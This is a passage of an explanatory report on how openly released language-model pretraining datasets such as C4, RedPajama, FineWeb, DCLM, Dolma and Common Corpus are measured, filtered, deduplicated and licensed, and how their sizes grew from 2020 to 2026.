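# The growth of openly released pretraining datasets, 2020 to 2026

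## What does a dataset's token count measure?

A pretraining dataset is a large collection of text from which a language model first learns. During pretraining, the model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, and this teaches it the structure of language and facts about the world. The companies behind the best-known models seldom release the text they use, but since 2020 universities, nonprofits and some companies have released datasets that anyone can download. An early example is C4, which Google researchers built from one crawl of the web. Later ones include RedPajama, from the company Together AI, and Dolma, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (AI2).

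Pretraining datasets are usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Reported sizes range from about 156 billion tokens for C4 to about 240 trillion for DCLM-Pool, a collection of almost unfiltered web text. These two counts are hard to compare because they come from different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and because C4 was counted after cleaning and DCLM-Pool before it.

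### Tokens and tokenizers

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from sample text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the sample, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

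Developers train their tokenizers on different samples, so the same text yields different token counts. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, program code and the digits of pi. For most kinds of text, the highest and lowest numbers of characters per token differed by about 20 to 50%, and for emoji and numbers they differed by 100%. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in DeepSeek's V3 model and nine in Meta's first Llama models. The paper also tests the rule of thumb that a token equals about 0.75 words and finds it too simple. On the 10,000 most frequent English words, some tokenizers averaged closer to 0.6 words per token.

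The kind of text can affect a token count more than the choice of tokenizer does. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a dataset of the same name, uses one tokenizer throughout. It counts 407.1 billion tokens in 257.6 billion words of government text, about 1.6 per word, and 283.2 billion tokens in 77.7 billion words of program code, about 3.6 per word. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a paper on a family of Romanian language models, reports the size of each source in its corpus in documents, words, characters and bytes rather than tokens, because token counts are "a property of the tokenizer, not of the text".

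### From a web crawl to a dataset

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has saved web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack (2024), who interviewed its director and main engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes. Common Crawl stresses that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it.

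The archive comes in periodic snapshots. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages in that month's snapshot, 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The other two-thirds or so are at addresses crawled before, and a page is archived again even if it has not changed.

Common Crawl offers each snapshot in three formats. WARC files hold the pages as the crawler received them, including their code. WAT files hold metadata, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted. Dataset builders either use the WET text or extract text from the WARC files themselves.

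What happens next varies, but many builders have used CCNet, a set of programs from Facebook's AI researchers. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, start with the 20 to 30 terabytes of plain text in one snapshot and work in this order:

- Deduplication removes paragraphs that also occur on other pages. Repeated paragraphs make up 70% of the text, and many are menus, cookie warnings and contact details.
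- Language identification sorts pages by language. A classifier scores each page, and the program discards any page whose best score is 0.5 or lower.
- Quality scoring compares each page with Wikipedia. A small language model trained on Wikipedia tries to predict the page, and the worse it does, the higher the page's "perplexity". Pages with low perplexity go into a part called the head, and the others into the middle or the tail.

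Wenzek and colleagues delete nothing at the scoring step, because some of the tail is valid text that differs from Wikipedia, such as blog comments. Other builders delete a great deal. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) wanted only English text for *Dolma*, and CCNet reduced their web text from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. The language filter alone removed 61.7% of the bytes. They then removed paragraphs without closing punctuation, toxic sentences and more duplicates. Across all sources, Dolma shrank from roughly 200 terabytes of raw text to about 11.

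### Four quantities that pass for size

A dataset's published "size" may be any of these:

- The raw pool is the text extracted from a crawl, with little or no filtering.
- The curated dataset is what remains after filtering and deduplication, ready for training.
- Unique tokens are those left when repeated text counts only once. A curated dataset can still hold repeats, for instance if its builders looked for copies within each snapshot but not between snapshots.
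- Training tokens are all the tokens a model processes during training, counted again on every pass.

Suppose a group extracts 1,000 billion tokens from several snapshots. Filtering leaves 300 billion, of which 100 billion duplicate text in other snapshots. The group removes these duplicates and trains a model on the remaining 200 billion tokens three times. The model has then processed 600 billion training tokens, but only 200 billion of them are unique.

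A model can also be trained on fewer tokens than its dataset contains. The download page for AI2's *Dolma* (2023) lists 2,308.5 billion tokens in version 1.7, but AI2 trained OLMo 7B-v1.7 on 1,715.1 billion. It used half of the main Common Crawl portion, half of C4, all of most other sources, and Wikipedia twice. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained two models on text from the same collection, one for 1 trillion tokens and the other for 2 trillion, and neither number is the size of the collection.

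### Why terabytes convert poorly into tokens

Some builders give size in terabytes, which avoids the tokenizer but has other problems, most obviously that the figure depends on compression. The August 2026 snapshot is 360 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes) and 84.8 tebibytes as compressed WARC files. Its extracted text, also compressed, is 5.8 tebibytes.

C4 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists it at 305 gigabytes of compressed files. AI2 gives 790 gigabytes for the plain text. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists its own copy at 807 gibibytes, or about 866 gigabytes. The TensorFlow copy is probably larger because it includes metadata, since distributors commonly store a web address and a date with each page.

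The token count of a text also depends on its language. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, averages 4.99 bytes per token on English, 3.21 on code and 1.91 on Brahmic scripts, the family to which most Indian scripts belong. At those rates, a terabyte of plain text comes to about 200 billion tokens in English, 310 billion in code and 520 billion in Brahmic scripts. The higher count does not mean more content, because languages carry different amounts of information per byte. For that reason, *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) rejects bytes per token as a measure across languages and compares translations of the same text instead.

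Converting between terabytes and tokens preserves the ranking of datasets by size better than the ratios between them. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists DCLM-Pool at 340 terabytes and its own dataset, RedPajama-V2, at 270. DCLM-Pool is about a quarter larger in terabytes but nearly twice as large in tokens.

### C4 and its versions

Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They kept pages that a classifier judged to be English with a probability of at least 0.99. They deleted lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation. They also deleted pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word from a published blocklist of obscene terms. At first Google released only the programs for rebuilding C4, which cost thousands of dollars to run. Dodge and colleagues then put the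 text itself online in three versions.

| Version of C4 | Tokenizer | Tokens | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | spaCy | 1.4 trillion | Dodge and colleagues |
| Cleaned, without the blocklist | spaCy | 198 billion | Dodge and colleagues |
| Fully cleaned | spaCy | 156 billion | Dodge and colleagues |
| Fully cleaned | GPT-NeoX | 175 billion | AI2 |
| Fully cleaned | Llama | 198 billion | AI2 |

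The last three rows are counts of the same text, about 365 million pages. SpaCy is a language-processing library whose tokenizer works roughly word by word, so its 156 billion is close to a plain word count, which AI2 puts at 153 billion. The tokenizers of the GPT-NeoX and Llama language models split rarer words into pieces, so their counts are higher. Weber and colleagues also give 175 billion for C4 without naming a tokenizer, but the figure matches the GPT-NeoX count.

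The figure of 198 billion appears in two rows by coincidence. One row counts a larger body of text in near-words, and the other counts a smaller body in word pieces. The blocklist removed 30 million pages and 42 billion tokens, about a fifth of what the other filters had left, but a reader who took the two figures for the same measurement would conclude that it removed nothing. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

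The token count for C4 changes by up to 27% depending on the tokenizer. Cleaning reduces the count from 1.4 trillion to a ninth of that. The 1.4 trillion covers only the pages in the Common Crawl snapshot that were identified as English.

### RedPajama-V2 and its parts

RedPajama-V2 draws on 84 Common Crawl snapshots, from 2014 to April 2023. Weber and colleagues processed the WET text with CCNet and kept documents of every quality level in five languages (English, German, French, Spanish and Italian). They attached quality measurements to the better-scoring documents so that users could do their own filtering.

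| Part of RedPajama-V2 | Documents (billions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 113.3 | 123.7 |
| Head and middle only | 32.8 | 50.7 |
| Head and middle, exact duplicates removed | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| English portion of the deduplicated text | 14.5 | 20.5 |

A single release can be described as having 100 trillion, 30 trillion or 20 trillion tokens. The title of Together AI's 2023 announcement, *RedPajama-Data-v2*, gives 30 trillion, and the announcement's opening sentence adds "100+ trillions raw". The later paper gives more than 100 trillion as its main figure. The deduplicated English text in the better-scoring parts of the dataset comes to 20.5 trillion tokens.

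All these counts are estimates. Weber and colleagues ran Mistral's tokenizer on a random sample of 100 million documents, fewer than one in a thousand, and scaled up the result. Sampling error should be small with a sample that large, but a different tokenizer could change the totals by trillions of tokens.

The figure of 30.4 trillion probably overstates the number of unique tokens. Together AI calls this text "filtered and deduplicated", but the filtering only selected languages, removed repeated paragraphs with CCNet and omitted the tail. Soldaini and colleagues describe the dataset as "only lightly-curated". The deduplication caught exact copies of whole documents, so a page that differs from an earlier capture by one date still counts as new. The release includes fingerprints for finding such near-copies, but users have to remove them themselves. The 30.4 trillion tokens are therefore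 closer to a raw pool than to a curated dataset such as Dolma, which has 3 trillion.

Removing exact copies alone cut the head and middle by 40%, from 50.7 to 30.4 trillion tokens. Wenzek and colleagues wrote in 2019 that monthly snapshots overlap little. That may be true of two neighbouring months, but it doesn't describe nine years of snapshots well.

### Two senses of "open"

A dataset is openly accessible if anyone can download it for free, but it is openly licensed only if its text is in the public domain or under a licence that permits reuse. Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition, which requires the copyright holder to have allowed anyone to use, change and share the work for any purpose. Creative Commons licences that require only attribution meet this definition, but those that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not.

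The licence on a dataset's download page may not cover the documents in the dataset. Dolma and FineWeb, a large web dataset from the company Hugging Face, both carry the ODC-By licence, which covers only the collection. Copyright in the documents stays with their authors. Access can also end when rights holders object. Weber and colleagues included Books3, a collection of books, in RedPajama-V1 and later took it down over copyright.

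Which dataset is the largest depends on the meaning chosen. In October 2023 Together AI believed RedPajama-V2 was the largest public dataset for training language models, and DCLM-Pool has since passed it. Both consist of ordinary web pages, most of them under copyright, so neither qualifies as the largest openly licensed dataset. Kandpal and colleagues claim that the Common Pile does, with 7.6 terabytes of text against 7.4 for Common Corpus. Common Corpus also claims, in its subtitle, to be the largest collection of "ethical data".

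A lead of under 3% in terabytes is weak evidence that one dataset has more tokens, because terabytes track tokens only loosely. Common Corpus also covers more languages than the other dataset and holds much less English. Kandpal and colleagues were stricter about licences. They left out OpenAlex, an index of research papers that Common Corpus draws on, because OpenAlex's licence information is unreliable. KL3M, a third collection, excludes even text under the Creative Commons licence that Wikipedia uses. It consists almost entirely of government documents and comes to 3 terabytes.

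## How fast did open datasets grow from 2020 to 2026?

The largest curated English dataset that anyone could download had about 300 billion tokens at the end of 2020 and 15 trillion in April 2024, a growth factor of about 3.2 a year. Since then, English web text datasets have grown more slowly, by 5 to 20% a year depending on which dataset marks the end of the period. Collections of code, PDFs and text in other languages have grown faster, and models now generate a large share of the new tokens.

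### The main releases

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released the Pile in late December 2020. It combined web pages with sources such as PubMed, Stack Exchange and program code. Kandpal and colleagues, who include EleutherAI members, report its size as 300 billion tokens, counted with OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer.

A much larger English dataset did not appear until 2023. That April, Together AI released RedPajama-V1, a 1.2-trillion-token imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama models. In June, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi described RefinedWeb, a web dataset of 5 trillion tokens, but released only about 600 billion of them. AI2 released the first version of Dolma in August.

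Hugging Face's FineWeb raised the total to 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, using 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Hugging Face has since added newer snapshots, and the dataset page gives the size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens. DCLM-Pool and a small curated extract, DCLM-Baseline, followed in June 2024. Both belong to DataComp-LM (DCLM), a contest to see who can filter the same pool best.

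Later datasets include more text written by models. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes an English dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. For Nemotron-CC's successors, the table below uses token counts from Marin, an open project for training language models. Marin counts every dataset with the Llama 3 tokenizer. The most recent entry is Atlantic-CC, from Liang (2026), *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*. The openly licensed Common Corpus dates from November 2024 and has 2,003,039,184,047 tokens, according to Willison (2024), *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset*.

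Each date is the month in which the builders made the text available or published the paper announcing it. C4 is dated to April 2021, when AI2 put the text online, although Google described it in October 2019. Growth from C4 to FineWeb is 4.4 times a year using the 2021 date and 2.7 times a year using the 2019 date. Atlantic-CC takes the date of its paper because Liang announced code and models for reproducing the data.

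| Released | Dataset | Tokens | Tokenizer | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2020 | The Pile | 300 billion | GPT-2 | Curated | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Apr. 2021 | C4 | 175 billion | GPT-NeoX | Curated | AI2 |
| Apr. 2023 | RedPajama-V1 | 1.2 trillion | – | Curated | Together AI |
| June 2023 | RefinedWeb, public part | 600 billion | – | Curated | TII |
| Not released | RefinedWeb, full size | 5 trillion | – | Curated | TII |
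| Aug. 2023 | Dolma | 3 trillion | Llama | Curated | AI2 |
| Oct. 2023 | RedPajama-V2, everything | 123.7 trillion | Mistral | Raw pool | Weber and colleagues |
| Apr. 2024 | FineWeb | 15 trillion | GPT-2 | Curated | *FineWeb* |
| June 2024 | DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion | GPT-NeoX | Raw pool | DCLM |
| June 2024 | DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | GPT-NeoX | Curated | DCLM |
| Nov. 2024 | Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | – | Openly licensed | Willison |
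| Dec. 2024 | Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | – | Curated, 30% synthetic | NVIDIA |
| June 2025 | Common Pile | 8 terabytes | – | Openly licensed | Kandpal and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Essential-Web | 24 trillion | – | Lightly filtered | Essential AI |
| Aug. 2025 | Nemotron-CC-v2 | 5.8 trillion | Llama 3 | Curated, 43% synthetic | Marin |
| Late 2025 | HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion | – | Curated, multilingual | HPLT |
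| Nov. 2025 | Dolma 3 | 9.3 trillion | – | Curated | AI2 |
| Dec. 2025 | Nemotron-CC-v2.1 | 2.5 trillion | Llama 3 | Curated, 96% synthetic | Marin |
| By 2026 | FineWeb, extended | 18.5 trillion | – | Curated | Hugging Face |
| Dec. 2026 | Atlantic-CC | 17.1 trillion | – | Curated | Liang |

To make Essential-Web, the company Essential AI removed duplicates and the worst pages, then labelled the rest by topic and quality so that users could do their own filtering. The dataset fits none of the usual kinds well. HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies) is a project funded by the European Union that covers nearly 200 languages.

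### English web text before and after April 2024

Between the Pile and FineWeb, dataset size grew by a factor of about 3.2 per year. They are the most comparable pair because both token counts use the GPT-2 tokenizer. FineWeb is 50 times as large and came 40 months (3.33 years) later. The yearly growth factor is the size ratio raised to the power of one over the number of years between the datasets, or 50^(1/3.33).

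| From | To | Months | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | RedPajama-V1 | 28 | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| RedPajama-V1 | FineWeb | 12 | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| The Pile | FineWeb | 40 | 50 times | 3.2 times |
| FineWeb | Essential-Web | 14 | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| FineWeb | Atlantic-CC | 32 | 1.14 times | 1.05 times |
| The Pile | Atlantic-CC | 72 | 57 times | 2.0 times |

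The last row shows that open datasets have doubled every year on average since 2020, but they did not grow at that rate during any part of the period. Most of the growth came in the year between RedPajama-V1 and FineWeb.

Even that jump partly reflects what companies chose to release. TII already had 5 trillion tokens of filtered web text in June 2023. If it had published all of them, open datasets would have grown about 3.1 times a year from the Pile to RefinedWeb, and at a similar rate from RefinedWeb to FineWeb.

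Open datasets have grown much more slowly since April 2024. Atlantic-CC is 14% larger than the original FineWeb and slightly smaller than the extended one. FineWeb's extension from 15 to 18.5 trillion tokens amounts to growth of 8% a year over the 32 months to December 2026. Essential-Web is larger, at 24 trillion tokens, and using it as the end point raises growth over that period to 19% a year. But its filtering is lighter than FineWeb's, so some of the difference is text that Hugging Face would have removed. The tokenizer is unconfirmed for all of these later counts, and differences between tokenizers alone could produce the 14% gap between Atlantic-CC and the original FineWeb.

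Growth slowed because dataset builders had already processed most of the Common Crawl archive. C4 used one Common Crawl snapshot and FineWeb used 96. FineWeb averages about 156 billion tokens per snapshot, slightly less than C4 got from its one, so nearly all the growth between them came from processing more of the archive. By the beginning of 2025, the FineWeb team had "effectively exhausted" the archive's HTML pages, according to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025).

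New Common Crawl snapshots still add text. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages, 767.9 million of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. But at FineWeb's average number of tokens per snapshot, even twelve snapshots a year would add only 1.9 trillion tokens, about a tenth of FineWeb's present size. A dataset can grow faster than that only if its builders also relax or improve their filters.

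Other curated datasets grew after 2024, but from a lower base. Dolma went from 3 trillion tokens to 9.3 trillion in 27 months, growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year, but AI2 was mostly catching up with the size FineWeb had already reached.

### Raw pools and multilingual text

Raw pools grew faster than curated datasets, then stopped growing. The uncleaned English version of C4, which AI2 put online in 2021, has 1.4 trillion tokens. Three years later, DCLM-Pool had 240 trillion, an increase of about 5 times a year. Here too, the builders were working through a backlog of snapshots.

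DCLM-Pool, released in June 2024, was still the largest dataset in the table in December 2026, so the growth rate since its release is zero. The rate from RedPajama-V2 in October 2023 is 2.7 times a year if measured to DCLM-Pool's release, and 1.2 times a year if measured to December 2026. The pause is weak evidence about the supply of text, because DCLM-Pool contains only pages crawled before 2023, and anyone willing to pay for the processing and storage could build a larger pool from the snapshots since then.

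Multilingual datasets grew differently because they started large. Google's mC4, a version of C4 in 101 languages, had 6.3 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as the Pile, and AI2 put it online in 2021. HPLT 3.0 has 30 trillion, so the largest multilingual collection grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year over roughly four and a half years. HPLT's previous release, about a year earlier, had 8 trillion tokens, so the collection grew nearly fourfold between releases, although the two counts may be based on different tokenizers.

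HPLT also uses the Internet Archive, so it can include pages that Common Crawl lacks. Multilingual text has grown more than English text since 2024 on any of these comparisons, but its long-run growth rate is well below that of the English datasets before 2024, which grew by a factor of 3.2 a year.

### Synthetic text in NVIDIA's later releases

NVIDIA's Nemotron releases suggest that additional English tokens increasingly come from synthetic text. The original Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion tokens, excluding its synthetic part. By Marin's counts, Nemotron-CC-v2 has 3.3 trillion tokens of collected text and 2.5 trillion that models wrote or translated. Version 2.1 has 93 billion collected tokens and 2.4 trillion synthetic ones.

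The synthetic share is even higher when users keep only the best pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, describes a training mixture that uses both later versions without their lower-quality parts. About three quarters of the remaining tokens are rephrasings, translations into English, or questions and answers based on web documents. A growth rate that includes these tokens reflects both how much text NVIDIA found and how much computing it used for rewriting.

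### Code, PDFs and books

Code has grown faster than any other large category since 2024. The Stack is a collection of public code from GitHub. Hugging Face lists the dataset's training versions at about 200 billion tokens for v1, 550 billion for v2 and 4.9 trillion for v3. The code in v2 dates from 2023 and the code in v3 from August 2025, so it grew ninefold in about two years, roughly tripling each year.

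The training version of Hugging Face's GitHub collection grew from 2.0 to 15.9 terabytes. The full collection, before selection for training, grew from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes, a factor of 1.7. More than half of the training version's growth, on a multiplicative scale, came from keeping 14% of the full collection instead of 3%. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the new training version covers 173 million repositories and leaves out GitHub discussions and documentation. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* also offers the full collection, with near-copies marked but not removed, for people who prefer to make their own selection.

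After processing the web pages, Hugging Face turned to PDFs. They make up only about 0.6% of the files in Common Crawl, and earlier dataset builders mostly ignored them because their text is hard to extract. Until April 2025, Common Crawl also cut off files at 1 megabyte. In one 2023 snapshot, this affected a quarter of the PDFs but only 2% of the web pages.

To build FinePDFs, Hugging Face went back to the original addresses of 303 million cut-off files. Many of the older links were dead, but it recovered 162 million files, of which 137 million were PDFs. Adding the files that were already complete, then removing exact copies and damaged files, left 1.29 billion PDFs. A program extracted text directly where it could, and a slower model read scanned pages as images. FinePDFs has more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. That is a fifth of the original FineWeb's size, drawn from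 a tiny fraction of the crawl. The nearest earlier collection, CCpdf, had indexed about 1.1 million documents, too few for a meaningful growth rate.

Books add far fewer tokens. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, containing 242 billion tokens. Google scanned them in a project that began in 2006. The library's whole scanned collection comes to about 250 billion tokens, so it can add little more, and growth will depend on other libraries. Marin counts 204 billion tokens in the same release, 16% fewer, probably because it uses a different tokenizer.

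### Books3 and openly licensed datasets

Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, was part of both the Pile and RedPajama-V1. Together AI removed it from RedPajama-V1 over copyright, and its host took it offline in August 2023 after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The published sizes of both datasets still include it. Using only openly licensed text avoids the risk of such removals but leaves much less text to choose from.

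The largest collection of openly licensed and public-domain text grew quickly for a short time. The Open License Corpus had 228 billion tokens in August 2023, and Common Corpus had 2 trillion in November 2024, a 5.7-fold increase per year. Almost half of Common Corpus, 927 billion tokens, was public-domain books, newspapers and similar texts. Government, financial and legal documents supplied another 388 billion. The 2026 conference version of the *Common Corpus* paper still gives the total as about 2 trillion.

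The Common Pile appeared in June 2025 with 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. It has no official token count, but Marin lists 28 parts of it totaling about 690 billion tokens, slightly more than half of them program code. The English part of Common Corpus comes to 1.02 trillion tokens with the same tokenizer. Marin's figure for the Common Pile leaves out some text, including code in less common programming languages, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two is larger. But it suggests that the Common Pile did not raise the maximum size of openly licensed datasets much beyond 2 trillion tokens, if at all.

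Determining the legal status of works is a large part of the difficulty. Kandpal and colleagues found that automatic tools for identifying licences were too unreliable for most sources other than code, so they relied on trusted metadata and manual checks. Few public-domain works have machine-readable labels showing their status. The group sees more potential in libraries and museums, and expects that rescanning the nearly 300,000 old books already in the collection with current software would produce better text.

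Kandpal and colleagues tested whether openly licensed text is good enough by training two models, called Comma, for 1 and 2 trillion tokens. Each has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the result shows that using openly licensed text need not reduce performance at that scale, but it doesn't extend to models trained on ten or twenty times as many tokens.

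In a smaller experiment, Kandpal and colleagues compared the datasets directly by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile did better than Common Corpus, KL3M and the Open License Corpus, about as well as the Pile, and worse than FineWeb. They attribute the gap with FineWeb to its larger starting pool, which lets its builders discard more. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. If they are right, the limited supply of openly licensed text reduces the quality of these datasets as well as their size.

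### Why published sizes do not add up

The published sizes of five English datasets in the table (the extended FineWeb, Essential-Web, Atlantic-CC, Nemotron-CC and DCLM-Baseline) add up to about 70 trillion tokens. All five come from Common Crawl, so the same page can appear in every one of them. If Essential-Web contained everything in the other four, the combined collection would have only 24 trillion tokens, and some of those could still be repeats.

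Marin tries to use as much open data as its licensing rules allow, so its inventory is the most useful evidence of the combined size of open data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that the September 2026 inventory lists 152 open datasets, with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, counted with the Llama 3 tokenizer. Most of the tokens come from AI2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and HPLT.

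Held writes that deduplication across the whole inventory removed 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens, or 8.4%. A figure caption in the same post, "Datakit removes most tokens during deduplication", seems to contradict this, but it is most likely loosely worded (Datakit is Marin's processing software). Deduplication accounts for more than 99% of the tokens removed, which may be the intended meaning. The only other removal step, which deletes text that overlaps with test questions, removed 13.66 billion tokens. On Held's numbers, about 23.1 trillion tokens remained.

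An overlap of 8.4% looks low given Held's own remark that many open datasets are "largely duplicates". The choice of datasets probably explains part of the difference. An earlier list from Marin, with about 18 trillion tokens, does not include FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline or either RedPajama dataset, so much of the most obvious duplication was not counted.

Deduplication also misses text that repeats the same content in different words. Marin's earlier list contains 1.52 trillion tokens of web text in many languages and another 1.52 trillion of the same text in English translation. It also includes NVIDIA's rephrased pages alongside collected ones. Models wrote or translated about 40% of the tokens on that list. Deduplication will treat nearly all of this as new text, although much of the information in it already appears elsewhere in the inventory.

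## Why do datasets from the same crawl differ so much in size, and are larger ones better?

Datasets made from Common Crawl range from about 1 trillion to 240 trillion tokens, mainly because their builders start with similar text but discard different amounts of it. Most of the gap arises because some builders use a classifier to keep only the pages that look best, and some remove copies across the whole archive instead of within each snapshot. Larger datasets are not generally better. Models do best on strictly filtered text in short training runs, but looser filtering helps when a model would otherwise have to repeat the same text many times.

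### What each step removes

Many crawled pages contain little text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), only 58% of Common Crawl's page captures yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. The table shows what remained after each later step in three pipelines.

| Dataset | Stage | Remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Extracted text (DCLM-Pool) | 240 trillion tokens | – |
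| DCLM | After rule-based filters | about 31 trillion tokens | 13% |
| DCLM | After deduplication and a classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 3.8 trillion tokens | 12% |
| FineWeb | After basic filters | 36 trillion tokens | – |
| FineWeb | After deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion tokens | 56% |
| FineWeb | After further filters | 15 trillion tokens | 75% |
| FineWeb-Edu | After a classifier | 1.3 trillion tokens | 9% |
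| Dolma 3, web pages | Extracted text | 252.6 billion documents | – |
| Dolma 3, web pages | After filtering | 38.7 billion documents | 15% |
| Dolma 3, web pages | After deduplication | 9.7 billion documents | 25% |

The figure of 31 trillion is an estimate. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran DCLM's filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. Applied separately, the English filter kept 28.2% of the sample, a filter against repeated lines and phrases kept 45.3%, and a requirement for at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", kept 50.4%. If these three filters removed pages independently, together they would keep about 6%. The full set of rules kept 13%, so the filters must often remove the same pages.

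The whole DCLM pipeline kept 2.1% of the sample, but DCLM-Baseline is 1.6% of the full pool. The difference is probably because a small random sample contains few copies of the same page, so deduplication had little to remove.

DCLM and FineWeb are close in size up to this point. Both teams took their basic filtering rules from RefinedWeb, which left DCLM with 31 trillion tokens and FineWeb with 36 trillion, although the snapshots and tokenizers differ. The DCLM team then kept only the 10% of documents that a classifier scored highest. Hugging Face did not use a quality classifier on FineWeb, and when it applied one to make FineWeb-Edu, the result was smaller than DCLM-Baseline.

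To build that classifier, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B model score 500,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. Running it on all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU hours. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, and lowering the threshold to 2 left 5.4 trillion.

The choice of threshold also affects what models learn. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on FineWeb. Thresholds above 3 raised those scores further but lowered results on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. A "high-quality" page is therefore one that helps with the tests the builders care about, and different tests would justify a different dataset size.

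AI2 kept 3.8% of the documents when it built the web portion of Dolma 3. Deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that remained after filtering. Hugging Face's deduplication removed 44% for FineWeb, but that is a share of tokens rather than documents.

### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different snapshots

Hugging Face deduplicated FineWeb with MinHash, a method for finding near-copies without comparing every pair of documents in full. It computed 112 short fingerprints for each document, in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as copies if all eight fingerprints matched in at least one group. Two documents with similarity *s*, from 0 to 1, match with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 92% at 0.8.

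At first the team assumed that more deduplication was always better. It started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing every document that matched one in a newer snapshot. The oldest snapshots lost more than 90% of their text, and the whole dataset shrank from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A model trained on 350 billion of these tokens was hardly better than one trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated, and did much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

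To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 10% that had survived and another on text from the 90% it had removed. The model trained on the surviving text was worse. Good pages often stay online for years, so deduplication removes their copies from old snapshots when a newer copy exists. The pages left in the old snapshots included more lists, menus and other layout text.

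The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this data matched those trained on RefinedWeb. Hugging Face thinks deduplication helps mainly by removing huge groups of copies, some with hundreds of thousands of members, and that removing the last few copies of a page does harm. It also tried several lighter ways of deduplicating the 20 trillion tokens across snapshots, and all made the models worse.

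A later experiment supports part of this explanation. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on different samples of DCLM-Baseline, each 138 billion tokens long, and averaged their scores on 22 tests:

| Sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random documents | 44.4 |
| Random documents after removing all copies | 41.7 |
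| One copy of each document that occurs at least seven times | 45.8 |
| Whole groups of copies, keeping the original amount of repetition | 34.1 |

Documents with many copies are apparently better than average, but training on the copies themselves lowers scores a great deal. FineWeb's approach probably works because it gives widely repeated pages more weight, not because repetition itself is useful.

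The approach also makes FineWeb look larger than it is, because the same page can count once for every snapshot that captured it. The original 15 trillion tokens may contain roughly 3 trillion tokens of distinct text. This estimate assumes that FineWeb's final filters, which removed a quarter of the text that reached them, would have removed the same share of the abandoned version's 4 trillion tokens.

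### Nemotron-CC and synthetic text

Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nemotron-CC* that strict classifiers leave too little text for long training runs. They say the filtering behind datasets such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline removes about 90% of the text. That figure covers only the classifier step, since the full DCLM pipeline discards more than 98% of the raw pool.

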